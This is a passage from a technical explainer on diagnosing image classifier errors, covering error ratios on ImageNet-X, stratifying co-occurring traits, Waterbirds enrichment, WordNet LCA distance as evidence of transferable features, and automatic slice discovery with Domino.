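Blue scenes make up 80% of the errors in the collection where blue is common, but they are as likely to be misclassified as other scenes. In the collection where blue is rare, they make up only 60% of the errors but are six times as likely to be misclassified as other scenes. Someone looking through a page of errors would notice blue more in the first collection, where it doesn't affect the error rate.

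A page of errors shows P(blue | error), the share of errors that are blue. The question is whether blue scenes have a higher error rate, P(error | blue), than scenes in general. Bayes' theorem connects the two:

P(error | blue) / P(error) = P(blue | error) / P(blue)

The missing quantity is P(blue), the share of all land scenes that are blue. A random sample is enough to estimate it, so the comparison needn't take much work. Han and Zou don't report it for GIC, and their 28.7% seems to measure the direction of the errors, not their colour.

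### The same comparison on ImageNet

Youbi Idrissi, Bouchacourt and colleagues (2022), in *ImageNet-X*, calculated this ratio for real classifiers and called it the error ratio:

error ratio = (1 − accuracy on images with the trait) / (1 − overall accuracy)

A ratio of 1 means that the trait is as common among the errors as in the whole dataset. In the invented collections, blue has a ratio of 1 where it is common and 3 where it is rare. (The ratio is 3 rather than 6 because it compares blue scenes with all scenes, which include the blue ones.)

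Annotators compared each of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images with three typical images of the same class. They ticked any of 16 factors that made the image different, such as pose, background, texture or size, and explained their choice in a sentence. One popular vision transformer misclassified 16% of images overall, but about a third of those with unusual texture, an object blocking the view or an unusual subcategory (such as a rare breed). The error ratios for these three factors were between 2.02 and 2.11. The 2,200 networks tested, which had different designs and training, tended to make more errors on the same kinds of images.

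The ratio can't exceed 1 divided by the trait's share of all images, even if every error has the trait. Annotators ticked pose and background on around 80% of the images, so the ratio for either couldn't exceed about 1.25. For most of their analysis, Youbi Idrissi's team therefore kept only one main factor per image, the ticked factor closest in meaning to the annotator's sentence. The transformer appeared robust to pose by this measure.

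Two features of the study make the ratios harder to interpret as evidence about the networks. The typical images were the ones that a ResNet-50 had classified correctly with the most confidence, so the ratios measure differences from images that were already easy for a network. The team also found that the original labels were least reliable for the same factors that were difficult for the best networks. Part of a ratio of 2 may therefore come from bad labels, so the labels have to be checked before the comparison.

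### Separating traits that occur together

In the collection where blue is rare, blue scenes clearly have a higher error rate. But blue may not be the cause, because blue land scenes are also more likely to contain water.

The way to separate two traits is to compare images that differ in one but not the other. Statisticians call this stratification. Suppose that 50 of the 200 blue scenes contain real water, such as a river behind the trees, and the other 150 are blue only because of the sky. The 30 errors could fall in very different places:

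| Scenes | Number | Errors that favour water recognition | Errors that favour colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue, with real water | 50 | 24 (48%) | 8 (16%) |
| Blue, with only sky | 150 | 6 (4%) | 22 (14.7%) |
| All blue scenes | 200 | 30 (15%) | 30 (15%) |
| Not blue | 800 | 20 (2.5%) | 20 (2.5%) |

A classifier with errors of 24 and 6 mostly answers "water" when there is some water, and a blue sky makes hardly any difference. A classifier with errors of 8 and 22 answers "water" about equally often whether the blue is a river or the sky. Their totals for all blue scenes are the same, so someone who counted only blue and non-blue scenes could not tell them apart.

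The label check would have helped here as well, because "land" is a doubtful label for a scene with a river in it. If we remove the 50 scenes with real water, the classifier with errors of 24 and 6 has an error rate of 4% on the remaining blue scenes, close to its 2.5% on other scenes. The classifier with errors of 8 and 22 still has an error rate of 14.7% on the remaining blue scenes.

The 800 scenes without large blue areas provide a further test. Suppose 40 of them contain a green pond or a grey river. If 16 of the 20 errors fall on these 40, the classifier labels 40% of them "water", so it must be responding to something about water other than blue. If only one error falls on them, their error rate is 2.5%, the same as for the rest of the 800. That result, together with errors of 24 and 6 on the blue scenes, would suggest that the classifier detects blue water but not blue sky or green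 ponds.

None of these comparisons rules out every other trait. Rivers also have flat surfaces and straight edges, and their blue tends to be low in the picture, while the sky's is at the top. The classifier might respond to any of these traits. Each can be tested with its own split, but splitting the 50 scenes with real water by three more yes-or-no traits would leave eight sets of about six scenes, and some traits will not occur to anyone.

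Real images have the same problem. The sample image on ImageNet-X's annotation form shows a cow in water at a beach, and the ticked factors include pose, background, colour and small size. If a classifier gets it wrong, any of them could be responsible. The factors also vary by class. Compared with images of other classes, dog images differ more from their class's typical images in pose and background, and less in colour and pattern. A factor could therefore seem to cause errors only because it is common in difficult classes. Youbi Idrissi's team repeated the comparison within broad categories and found that the transformer was weak on blocked views of snakes and vessels, but not of clothing and household goods.

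### Where ordinary training fails on Waterbirds

*Just Train Twice* gives a real example where splitting the errors changes the conclusion. Its method depends on ERM's errors including many minority-group images, so the team checked this against the true group labels. They stopped ERM training early so that some training-set errors remained, then measured recall (the share of the worst group's images that were among the errors) and precision (the share of the errors that came from the worst group).

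The classifier misclassified 87.5% of waterbirds on land (recall), but these images made up only 19.1% of its errors (precision). That precision is still high for a group that makes up only 1.2% of the training images. The results were similar for blond men on CelebA, with a recall of 94.7% and a precision of 9.4% for a group that makes up 0.9% of the training images.

The team also reported each group's enrichment, which is its share of the errors divided by its share of the training images. This is the same quantity as the error ratio. Combined with the group sizes, it gives approximate error rates:

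| Group | Training images | Enrichment | Share of errors (approx.) | Error rate (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 15.92 | 19% | 88% |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 6.97 | 27% | 37% |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 2.40 | 53% | 13% |
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 0.02 | 1.5% | 0.1% |

More than half of the errors are waterbirds on water, where the background suggests the right answer. Yet the classifier gets only 13% of waterbirds wrong on water, compared with 88% on land. When both bird types are combined, the error rate is instead higher on water (about 17%) than on land (1.5%). These combined rates are misleading because most water backgrounds have a waterbird in front of them, and the classifier does worse on waterbirds overall. The team suspects it does worse on them because the waterbird label is rare.

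The error rate is much higher for images with mismatched backgrounds than for those with matched ones, both among waterbirds and among landbirds. An ERM classifier's error rates on test images differed in the same direction. This is good evidence that something about the background affects the predictions, but it doesn't show whether that something is water or the color blue.

The team also tested how much the individual images in the error set mattered for training the second classifier. Replacing each one with a random image from the same group lowered worst-group accuracy only from 86.7% to 86%. Removing all the waterbirds on water lowered it to 80.7%. For this method, the number of errors from each group therefore mattered much more than anything else the misclassified images had in common.

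### Small groups and traits found by looking

Error rates from small groups are unreliable. A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that captures the true rate about 95% of the time. In the invented collection with 200 blue scenes, the interval (by Wilson's method) is 10.7% to 20.6% for blue scenes and 1.6% to 3.8% for the others, so the difference is clear. With a tenth of the images and the same rates, there would be three errors among 20 blue scenes and two among 80 others. The intervals would then overlap, at 5.2% to 36.0% and 0.7% to 8.7%, and two or three unusual pictures could have produced the whole difference.

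Minority groups are small by definition. The Waterbirds dataset has 56 images of waterbirds on land in the training set, 133 in the validation set and 642 in the test set. For an error rate of 40%, the margin of error is roughly 13 percentage points with 56 images, 8 with 133 and 4 with 642. Splitting the group by three yes-or-no traits would leave about 80 images per subgroup in the test set, but seven in the training set.

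Rare error patterns may be impossible to check. Vasudevan's team looked for pairs of classes that ViT-3B often confused, but most pairs came up only once or twice in its 378 errors. The most common pairs, such as American chameleon and green lizard, came up five times.

Confidence intervals also assume that someone chose the trait before looking at the errors, but people usually scroll through the misclassified images until something stands out. Among dozens of possible traits, a few will be unusually common in any 50 images by chance, and a test on the same 50 images will seem to confirm them. ImageNet-X has 16 factors and 17 broad categories, which allows 272 comparisons. Even if none of the factors mattered, about 14 comparisons would pass the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance.

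The remedy is to use the first set of errors only to suggest a trait, and then to test that trait on other images. For GIC, researchers would collect new land scenes and decide in advance what counts as a large blue area, for instance a minimum share of pixels within a fixed range of colours. Someone who doesn't know GIC's answers would then mark which scenes contain real water. The researchers would look up those answers only after the marking was done, and compare the error rates for rivers, blue skies and everything else.

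## Measuring whether wrong labels are semantically close to right ones

Comparing error rates only works for traits someone has thought of. Another approach is to ignore what the images look like and examine which wrong label the classifier chose. Mistaking an ostrich for a crane seems better than mistaking it for a car, and some researchers take a tendency towards close mistakes as evidence that a classifier has learned the right features. Han and Zou reasoned similarly about GIC, but they judged the resemblance by eye, whereas the methods below calculate a distance for every error.

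### Confusion matrices

A confusion matrix is a table with a row for each true class and a column for each predicted class. Each cell counts the images that belong to the row's class and received the column's label. With invented numbers, a classifier tested on 100 images of each of four classes might produce this:

| True class | Labelled ostrich | Labelled crane | Labelled lion | Labelled car |
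|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ostrich | 80 | 12 | 7 | 1 |
| Crane | 9 | 88 | 2 | 1 |
| Lion | 2 | 1 | 96 | 1 |
| Car | 0 | 1 | 1 | 98 |

Correct predictions lie on the matrix's diagonal, and errors lie everywhere else. The matrix need not be symmetric. For example, this classifier labels seven ostriches as lions but only two lions as ostriches. For GIC's two background labels, the matrix has only two error cells, one for each direction of error.

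The confusion matrix doesn't show that a crane is more like an ostrich than a car is, so researchers usually take that information from WordNet.

### Distance in the WordNet hierarchy

WordNet is a large database of English words. As *'Part'ly first among equals* (2016) explains, it groups nouns into sets of synonyms, each expressing one concept, and links the sets by meaning. The most important link here is "is a". A golden retriever is a retriever, a retriever is a sporting dog, and the chain continues through "dog", "mammal" and "animal" to "entity" at the top. ImageNet took its classes from WordNet, so every class has a place in this hierarchy.

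The lowest common ancestor (LCA) of two classes is the most specific category that contains both. For an ostrich and a crane it is "bird". Shi, Gare and colleagues (2024), in *LCA-on-the-Line*, define the LCA distance between the true class y and the predicted class y′ as

D(y′, y) = f(y) − f(LCA(y, y′))

where f measures how specific a category is. The simplest choice for f is depth, the number of steps down from the top. Here is a small tree with the depths in brackets:

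- Thing (0)
  - Animal (1)
    - Bird (2): ostrich (3), crane (3)
    - Mammal (2): lion (3)
  - Vehicle (1)
    - Motor vehicle (2): car (3)

An ostrich labelled "crane" gets a distance of 3 − 2 = 1. The label "lion" gives 3 − 1 = 2, and "car" gives 3 − 0 = 3. The invented classifier made 20 errors on ostriches, so its average distance for them is (12 × 1 + 7 × 2 + 1 × 3) / 20 = 1.45. Correct predictions don't enter the average, so a classifier with very few errors can have a worse average than one with many.

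Depth is a poor measure of semantic distance when some branches of the hierarchy have more levels than others. *Semantic Depth Matters* (Filus, Romaszewski and Żarski, 2025) lists the full paths of a few classes. "Golden retriever" is at level 18, "garbage truck" is at level 12, and the most specific category they share is "whole", at level 4. If errors were scored by the number of levels from the true class up to the shared category, labelling the dog a truck would score 14, but the reverse error would score only 8.

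For their measurements, Shi and colleagues therefore use information content, f = −log₂ p, where p is the share of all the classes that fall under a category. In the small tree each class has p = 1/4 and so f = 2. "Bird" covers two of the four classes (f = 1), "animal" covers three (f = 0.42) and "thing" covers all four (f = 0):

| Label given to the ostrich | Lowest common ancestor | Distance by depth | Distance by information content |
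|---|---|---|---|
| Crane | Bird | 1 | 1 |
| Lion | Animal | 2 | 1.58 |
| Car | Thing | 3 | 2 |

In this version, the distance is log₂ n when n classes fall under the common ancestor, whatever the total number of classes. A ResNet-50 has an average distance of 6.54 on ImageNet, which corresponds to a common ancestor covering about 93 of the 1,000 classes.

The distance therefore also depends on which classes are in the dataset. ImageNet has more than 100 dog breeds, so two breeds that share nothing more specific than "dog" are over 6.6 apart, slightly more than the ResNet-50's average error. Two tools in a branch with only four classes are at most 2 apart, even if they look unrelated.

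LCA distance is useless with two classes, because their only common ancestor is the top of the tree and every error has a distance of log₂ 2 = 1. A land scene labelled "water" because of a river scores the same as one labelled "water" because of a blue sky. Splitting the Waterbirds backgrounds into their four original Places categories wouldn't help much. Confusing an ocean with a lake would then count as a closer error than confusing an ocean with a forest, but every error between water and land would still get the same score. Shi and colleagues expect the measure to separate models less well on datasets with few classes. This work is relevant to GIC for its reasoning from close errors to good features, which has been tested most thoroughly on ImageNet.

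### LCA distance and accuracy on unfamiliar images

If close errors come from good features, a model that makes them should perform better on unfamiliar images. Shi and colleagues tested this on 75 models trained by other teams. Of these, 36 were trained on ImageNet's class labels, and the other 39, including several versions of CLIP, were trained on images paired with text.

"LCA-on-the-Line" measured each model's accuracy and average lowest common ancestor (LCA) distance on ImageNet, then its accuracy on five other test sets. ObjectNet shows everyday objects with unusual backgrounds and viewpoints. ImageNet-Sketch contains drawings, ImageNet-R contains artworks and other renditions, and ImageNet-A contains photographs chosen because a ResNet-50 got them wrong. ImageNet-v2 is a new collection of photographs that closely resembles the original.

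The table gives R², the share of the variation in accuracy on each test set that a straight line can explain. A value of 1 would be a perfect fit.

| Test set | All 75 models: from ImageNet accuracy | All 75 models: from LCA distance | Label-trained: from accuracy | Label-trained: from LCA distance | Text-trained: from accuracy | Text-trained: from LCA distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ObjectNet | 0.273 | 0.915 | 0.900 | 0.908 | 0.945 | 0.936 |
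| ImageNet-Sketch | 0.075 | 0.816 | 0.824 | 0.798 | 0.860 | 0.850 |
| ImageNet-R | 0.020 | 0.779 | 0.801 | 0.768 | 0.851 | 0.867 |
| ImageNet-A | 0.009 | 0.704 | 0.523 | 0.549 | 0.578 | 0.691 |
| ImageNet-v2 | 0.962 | 0.339 | 0.996 | 0.976 | 0.996 | 0.956 |

Across all 75 models, LCA distance explains most of the variation in accuracy on the four unfamiliar test sets, while ImageNet accuracy explains little. For example, an ordinary ResNet-50 gets 73.3% of ImageNet right, and a CLIP model of similar design gets 57.9%. But the CLIP model's wrong labels are closer to the right ones on average (an LCA distance of 6.33 against 6.54), and it is more accurate on ObjectNet (39.8% against 31.6%).

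The order reverses on ImageNet-v2. Shi and colleagues suggest that its photographs resemble ImageNet's so closely that even spurious correlations carry over, so a model that relies on those correlations loses little accuracy.

LCA distance's advantage comes mostly from pooling the two families, as the separate columns for each family show. Among label-trained models, ImageNet accuracy predicts ObjectNet accuracy almost as well as LCA distance does (0.900 against 0.908), and among text-trained models it predicts slightly better than LCA distance. LCA distance has a clear lead only on ImageNet-A, and mainly for text-trained models. Within each family, the two measures also contain nearly the same information. ImageNet accuracy explains 97% of the variation in LCA distance among label-trained models and 94% among text-trained ones, but only 17% across both families together.

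Most of the difference between 0.915 and 0.273 comes from mixing two kinds of model. The text-trained models have lower ImageNet accuracy than the others at the same ObjectNet accuracy, so the two families fall on separate lines. Fitting one line to each family would explain at least 90% of the variation in ObjectNet accuracy across all 75 models, using ImageNet accuracy alone. LCA distance puts both families on one line, so it has the advantage of working without knowing which family a model belongs to.

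That is useful for choosing a model, but it is weaker evidence about features. The two families differ in their training images, their training objective and their use of text, and all of the label-trained models, but not all of the others, had learned from ImageNet. Any of these differences might affect both the errors on ImageNet and the accuracy elsewhere. A stronger test would compare many models that differ in the features they use but are more alike in these other ways.

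### From close errors to transferable features

Shi and colleagues explain their results with the example of an ostrich on grass. A model might learn to identify ostriches by their long legs and necks, or by the grass that often surrounds them. A drawing with no background still shows the long legs but not the grass. Long legs are therefore a transferable feature, meaning one that also works on other kinds of images, and grass is not.

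When a model mislabels an image, the features it uses match the wrong class better than the right one. A model that relies on long legs and necks will tend to confuse ostriches with other birds that have them, such as cranes and flamingos. If it relies on grass instead, it will tend to confuse ostriches with lions and jaguars, which also appear on grass. If this pattern holds in general, a low average LCA distance is a sign of transferable features.

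The crux is the assumption that transferable features follow the WordNet hierarchy and spurious ones don't. Shi and colleagues illustrate it with artificial data. Each example belongs to one of four classes and consists of three numbers, x₁, x₂ and x₃. The hierarchy puts classes 1 and 2 together and classes 3 and 4 together. The numbers vary randomly around these averages, and x₃ is noise with an average of 0 in every class:

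| Class | Average of x₁ | Average of x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | 17 |
| 3 | 15 | 7 |
| 4 | 17 | 21 |

On x₁, each class is closest to its relative in the hierarchy. On x₂, class 1 is closest to class 3 and class 2 is closest to class 4. The shifted test data contain x₁ but not x₂. One simple model learns from x₁ and the noise, and another learns from x₂ and the noise:

| Model | Error rate on ordinary test data | LCA distance of those errors | Error rate on shifted data |
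|---|---|---|---|
| Uses x₁ | 32.9% | 1.005 | 32.0% |
| Uses x₂ | 14.2% | 2.000 | 75.0% |

The model that uses x₂ makes fewer errors on ordinary data, but its wrong labels are further from the right ones in the hierarchy. On the shifted data, it does no better than guessing among four classes.

These results follow from the simulation's design. The averages make x₁ follow the hierarchy, and the designers chose to remove x₂ from the shifted data. If they had kept the same averages but removed x₁ instead, the model with the closer errors would have failed. The simulation shows that LCA distance can reveal whether a feature follows the hierarchy, but we need real images to test whether the features that follow it are also the ones that transfer.

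Waterbirds suggests that a semantically close error may still come from a spurious feature. Gulls and pelicans are related, and both often appear with the sea behind them. A classifier that relied on the sea might label a gull "pelican", and the error would have a small LCA distance even though it came from a spurious feature. The ostrich example supports the argument only because lions, which are distantly related to ostriches, also live on grass.

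### Related classes also look alike

Semantically related classes often share simple visual features, such as colour and rough outline. A classifier that responded only to these features would probably confuse two kinds of wading bird more often than a bird and a truck. Appearance alone could therefore produce semantically close errors.

Deselaers and Ferrari (2011), in *Visual and Semantic Similarity in ImageNet*, measured how closely looks and meaning go together, using about 9.4 million images in 14,791 categories. They described each image in three ways that don't require a trained neural network:

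- GIST records the strength and direction of edges in each part of the image.
- A colour histogram records how much of each colour the image contains.
- A bag of visual words counts small local patterns.

Visual distance computed with GIST grew steadily with semantic distance, measured by a WordNet distance that also uses the most specific common ancestor. The other two image descriptions followed a similar trend, so even the amounts of each colour in a picture carry some information about how closely two categories are related.

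Backgrounds contribute to this. When Deselaers and Ferrari repeated the GIST measurement on images cropped to the object, the visual distance between closely related categories rose much faster with semantic distance. They explain that categories such as dogs and horses often have similar backgrounds, which makes their full images look more alike than the animals themselves. Animals and man-made objects appear in very different surroundings, which adds to the difference between their images. Deselaers and Ferrari found the link between visual and semantic distance encouraging because it suggested that computers could learn semantic categories from visual descriptions. The link also means that a classifier relying on colours or backgrounds could easily make errors that look sensible in WordNet.

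Around 2010, image classifiers relied on features that people had designed by hand. Deng, Berg and colleagues (2010), in *What does classifying more than 10,000 image categories tell us?*, tested methods such as support vector machines and nearest-neighbour classifiers on ImageNet and examined how their performance related to the WordNet hierarchy. Interest in semantically close errors therefore predates the deep networks whose features LCA distance is now supposed to reveal.

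#### Looks, meaning and confusion on CIFAR-100

*Not just a matter of semantics* (2018) tested whether visual similarity, semantic similarity and classifier confusion are correlated with each other on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. Brust and Denzler calculated all three for every pair of classes and compared the rankings.

Semantic similarity was the average of five WordNet measures. Visual similarity was the average of two measures of pixel differences, a measure of structural similarity, the distance between GIST descriptors, and the confusions of five trained ResNet-32 networks. The visual average excluded the confusions when it was used to test the second hypothesis, because the test would otherwise have compared the confusions partly with themselves.

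A simple baseline records only whether two classes are the same. Any reasonable measure rates a class as most similar to itself, so some correlation is bound to appear. The useful question is how far WordNet improves on that baseline:

| Link | Rank correlation | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic and visual similarity | 0.23 | 0.17 |
| Visual similarity and confusion | 0.21 | – |
| Semantic similarity and confusion | 0.39 | 0.21 |

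As a second baseline, Brust and Denzler shuffled the classes' places in WordNet. The correlation between semantic and visual similarity then disappeared.

The networks' confusions correlate more strongly with WordNet similarity (0.39) than with the four simple measures of visual similarity (0.21), which suggests that simple visual similarity doesn't explain all the semantically close errors. As a rough check, if semantic similarity and the four measures have a correlation of about 0.23, adjusting for visual similarity only reduces the 0.39 to about 0.36.

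But the four measures may be too crude for the adjustment to mean much. Shifting an image by one pixel can considerably change its pixel differences from other images, even though it looks the same to a person. The five visual measures also correlated weakly with one another, at 0.17 on average, compared with 0.89 for the five semantic measures. A better measure of appearance might explain much more of the confusion. Brust and Denzler credit the networks' capacity for abstraction, which fits the result but isn't the only possible explanation.

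The strongest disagreements between visual and semantic similarity all involved the class "forest". WordNet places it far from animals, but photographs in several animal classes have forest-like backgrounds. If a network labels a deer among trees "forest", the LCA distance will be large, even though the network may have recognised what most of the picture shows. LCA distance alone therefore doesn't show whether an error came from recognising content or from a superficial cue.

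#### Scenes with water

A small experiment with scenes is closer to the GIC case. In *ClassSim*, Arino and Kikuta (2018) measured the similarity of two classes by how often trained networks confused them, averaging the error rates in the two directions. They applied this measure to 16 kinds of web images and compared it with an older one based on the colours and other simple properties of image patches.

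The class most similar to "city" was "buildings" according to the networks' confusions, but "ocean" according to the older measure, which was based on patch statistics. For "sunset", the most similar class was "sunrise" according to the confusions and the F-16 fighter jet according to the older measure. The networks clearly had better information than the patch statistics provided.

For water and sky, however, the two measures agreed. In both, the closest class to "ocean" was "bay" and the closest to "sky" was "clouds", and "bay" was grouped with "beach". Confusing an ocean with a bay doesn't by itself show semantic recognition, because simple properties such as colour lead to the same pair. Similarly, if a classifier for many kinds of scene replaced GIC and mostly confused lakes with oceans, it could still be relying on blue.

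#### Hierarchies made from image features

Shi and colleagues also replaced WordNet with hierarchies that contain no dictionary knowledge. For each of the 75 trained models, they averaged the model's internal features over the images in each class, then used a clustering program to sort the 1,000 classes into 2 clusters, then 4, then 8, up to 512. This gave 75 hierarchies, in which two classes count as close if they still share a cluster when the clusters are small.

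The table compares how strongly the resulting LCA distances correlate with accuracy elsewhere. It gives the size of each correlation (R² is its square), averaged over the 75 hierarchies in the last column:

| Test set | ImageNet accuracy | LCA distance from WordNet | LCA distance from clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| ObjectNet | 0.522 | 0.956 | 0.930 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 0.275 | 0.903 | 0.773 |
| ImageNet-R | 0.140 | 0.883 | 0.712 |
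| ImageNet-A | 0.094 | 0.839 | 0.662 |
| ImageNet-v2 | 0.980 | 0.582 | 0.815 |

The clusters do almost as well as WordNet on ObjectNet. They do clearly worse on drawings, renditions and ImageNet-A, but still predict far better than ImageNet accuracy does. Much of the success of LCA distance therefore depends only on knowing which classes produce similar features in a trained model, not on WordNet's account of what things are. WordNet may add something that explains the gap on the other three sets, but the clusters may also simply be a noisier hierarchy. The clusters aren't purely visual either, because the models that supplied the features had learned from class labels or text.

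Semantic closeness can also be used in training. Shi and colleagues kept the features of six networks fixed and trained new final layers with partial credit for related classes. They then averaged the weights of each new layer with those of an ordinarily trained one. For a ResNet-50, this raised accuracy on ImageNet-R from 36.5% to 42.5% and on ObjectNet from 43.2% to 45.5%, without lowering it on ImageNet. The other five networks gained between 0.3 and 1.9 points on the two test sets.

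Since the features didn't change, the improvement must come from weighting them differently. This supports a link between the hierarchy and transferable features better than a correlation across existing models does. Hierarchies made by clustering also helped, but less. In a version of the experiment that favoured unfamiliar images over ImageNet, a ResNet-18's accuracy on ImageNet-R rose from 31.9% to 35.1% with WordNet, and to between 32.4% and 33.7% with the four clustered hierarchies tested.

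#### Choosing classes for which looks and meaning disagree

Semantically close errors are most informative when the related classes look different. Brust and Denzler give the example of an orchid and a sunflower, which are both flowers but look quite different. *Unsupervised Learning on Neural Network Outputs* (2015) gives the opposite example of a soccer ball and a football helmet, which are close according to a network's outputs but far apart in WordNet.

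Pairs like these would make a better test than an average over all the errors. If a classifier often mistook orchids for sunflowers but rarely for unrelated things of the same shape and colour, appearance would be a poor explanation for its errors. A similar test for water would be to train a classifier on many scene types and look at its errors on green ponds. Labels such as "lake" would suggest that it recognises water, while labels such as "lawn" would suggest that it relies on colour. But the ponds might share ripples or reflections with lakes, so "lake" errors would rule out colour without proving that the classifier recognises water.

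### Similarity inside the classifier

WordNet shows which classes people consider related. A trained network also has its own record of which classes are similar, in the weights of its last layer. This layer has one list of weights, w, for each class, and the score for a class is the sum of the features weighted by that list. Two classes with similar weights therefore receive high scores from similar features. The usual measure of their similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two lists:

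cos(wᵢ, wⱼ) = (wᵢ · wⱼ) / (‖wᵢ‖ ‖wⱼ‖)

It is 1 if the lists point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles.

Filus and colleagues asked whether networks confuse classes that have similar weights. They used eight networks and Mini-ImageNet, a 100-class subset of ImageNet. For each network, they made one map linking the classes with the most similar weights and another linking the classes it confused most often. They then counted the links the two maps shared and looked up the level of each linked pair's common ancestor in WordNet.

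Networks that linked more closely related classes also tended to have more confusions that the weights could explain. Some agreement between weights and confusions is inevitable, though. If the features of a typical ostrich image line up with the weights for "ostrich", any class with similar weights will also get a high score, and it can score highest when the image is slightly unusual. The agreement shows that two classes share features in the network, but not whether those features are long legs or a grassy background.

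The common ancestor was on average at about level 7 to 8 for the networks, compared with about 8 to 9 for maps made directly from WordNet. Filus and colleagues describe levels 7 to 9 as specific categories, which is fair for some classes, such as "wheeled vehicle" at level 8. But level 7 on the path to "golden retriever" is "animal", which also includes ostriches and lions.

They applied the same measure to DINOv2, a model that learned from images without class labels or text, using its features in place of final-layer weights. Its average level was between 7.5 and 7.8, at least as high as that of most label-trained networks, which they found surprising. The result supports the objection from appearance, because similarities between images were apparently enough to bring related classes together.

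Some links between unrelated classes suggest particular cues. One network linked the toucan with the green mamba, a snake. Filus and colleagues attribute this to green markings on both animals and their similar surroundings. The same network linked "robin" with "stage", perhaps because of similar backgrounds, or because some musical instruments resemble branches. Another network linked "coral reef" with a mushroom that grows in clusters like corals, and with a fish that lives on reefs. These explanations come from looking at the images that fit each link best and worst, so they have the same weakness as Han and Zou's. A test would have to remove the green from the toucan images and check whether their scores for "green mamba" fell.

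### How the errors change during training

The semantic closeness of errors also depends on when in training it is measured. In *Inspecting Training Dynamics of Similarity Development in Supervised Vision Networks*, Filus and Żarski (2025) followed six networks through 400 passes over the Mini-ImageNet training set. At intervals, they compared the confusion matrix with the similarities in WordNet.

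Early errors were often between unrelated classes, even on typical images. The match with WordNet then improved quickly and peaked around the 25th pass, after which it declined slightly or levelled off. Accuracy kept rising substantially until somewhere between the 50th and 100th passes.

Filus and Żarski suggest that the networks had solved the easier cases by late in training. The remaining errors involved odd images, such as a dog hidden in a box or a tiny ant among larger objects, as well as some wrong labels. Because the set of errors changes, an average over errors can get worse while the classifier gets better. When comparing the LCA distance of two classifiers, it helps to check whether they also differ on images that both get wrong.

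The study also found that four of the networks had almost the same test accuracy, but their confusions matched WordNet and their own weights to different degrees. Filus and Żarski propose using such differences to choose between equally accurate models. It would take a separate test to find out whether the model whose wrong labels are closer to the right ones also relies less on backgrounds.

### Close errors when the object is missing

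Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026), in *How Far Is Too Far?*, provide the clearest evidence that backgrounds can lead to wrong labels that are semantically close to the right ones. They removed the main object from 1,137 ImageNet photographs, filled the gap to match its surroundings, and gave the resulting images to 35 models.

They measured the distance between classes by the cosine similarity of final-layer weights, averaged over ten trained networks, rather than by WordNet distance. This choice affected the results of another experiment, in which they pasted objects onto backgrounds from increasingly distant classes. Average accuracy fell steadily as the weight-based distance grew, by 14.5 percentage points from the nearest classes to the farthest, but when they sorted the same images by WordNet distance, accuracy fell and then rose. Both distances are called "semantic", but classes that are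 far apart by one measure need not be far apart by the other.

With the object missing, a group of six representative models still labeled it correctly in 13.3% of the scenes. Across all 35 models, 25.5% of the wrong labels were among the 25 classes nearest to the missing object's class. When Bersch and colleagues shuffled the true classes among the scenes, the share fell to 2.9%. The wrong labels were therefore about nine times as likely to be close to the right one as chance would predict.

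If the animal is removed from a photograph, leaving only sea, and a model labels the image as a different aquatic animal, the model cannot have recognised an animal in it. If the model gave the original photograph the same label, the error would look like confusion between two similar animals and might count as evidence of good features.

The distance measure accounts for some of this result. A network may give two classes similar weights because they share a background in the training images, which makes them near by definition. The 25.5% figure therefore doesn't carry over directly to WordNet distance. But shared backgrounds also link many classes that are close in WordNet, as Deselaers and Ferrari found for dogs and horses.

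Some of the more distant labels accurately described what remained in the picture, such as "seashore" for a coast or "valley" for a mountain scene. Under a score based on the missing object, these are worse errors than naming a similar animal that isn't there.

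## Finding groups of similar errors automatically

Slice discovery methods are programs that look for errors with a common cause, which can't be identified from the distance between the right and wrong labels. They search for error clusters, which are sets of misclassified images that share a recognisable trait, without needing anyone to suggest the trait first. Researchers also call these clusters error slices or blind spots.

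Most of the methods work in four steps:

1. A neural network turns each image into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that images the network treats as similar get similar lists.
2. A clustering program groups images with similar embeddings. Many programs also use the true and predicted labels, so that errors don't end up mixed with correct predictions that look like them.
3. The program ranks the clusters by error rate.
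4. A person, or a captioning program, names what the images in each high-ranking cluster have in common.

Such a method, applied to the land scenes in the GIC study, might return one cluster of forests beside rivers and another of meadows under a wide sky, each with a high share of scenes labelled "water".

### How Domino forms and names its clusters

*Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) uses embeddings from CLIP, a network that matches images with text. CLIP places images and phrases in the same embedding space, so a photograph of a lake should be near the phrase "a photo of a lake". This makes it possible to name the clusters later.

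Domino then fits a mixture model, which treats the images as if each came from one of 25 hidden clusters. Each cluster has a size, a typical embedding with some spread around it, a distribution of true labels and a distribution of predicted labels. Fitting means choosing all these settings to maximise

Σᵢ log Σⱼ P(Sⱼ) · P(zᵢ | Sⱼ) · P(yᵢ | Sⱼ)^γ · P(ŷᵢ | Sⱼ)^γ

where Sⱼ is cluster j, zᵢ is the embedding of image i, yᵢ is its true label and ŷᵢ is the classifier's prediction. The program alternates between two calculations. It works out how probable it is that each image belongs to each cluster, and then updates each cluster's settings from the images, weighted by those probabilities.

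The exponent γ controls how much the labels and predictions count compared with appearance. Suppose the classifier labelled a land scene "water", and the scene could belong to either of two equally large clusters of land scenes. The classifier labels 5% of the scenes in cluster A "water" and 50% of those in cluster B. The scene looks far more like those in A, which makes its embedding 1,000 times as likely there. With γ = 1, the prediction counts for B by a factor of only 10, so the scene goes to A. With γ = 10, the value Eyuboglu and colleagues use, that factor becomes 10¹⁰, and the scene goes to B. At that setting, the clusters mostly separate errors from correct predictions, and the errors are then divided further by appearance.

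The starting point also helps separate errors from correct predictions. Each cluster begins with images almost entirely from one cell of the confusion matrix, such as land scenes labelled "water". When Eyuboglu and colleagues started from appearance alone, the clusters mixed the two.

Domino picks out the clusters with many mistakes by comparing each cluster's distribution of predicted labels with its distribution of true labels and keeping the clusters where the two differ most. This rule can miss a cluster full of mistakes. If half of a cluster were land scenes labelled "water" and the other half were water scenes labelled "land", the two distributions would match and the cluster would score zero, although every prediction in it was wrong. Starting each cluster in a single cell of the confusion matrix makes such a mixture less likely.

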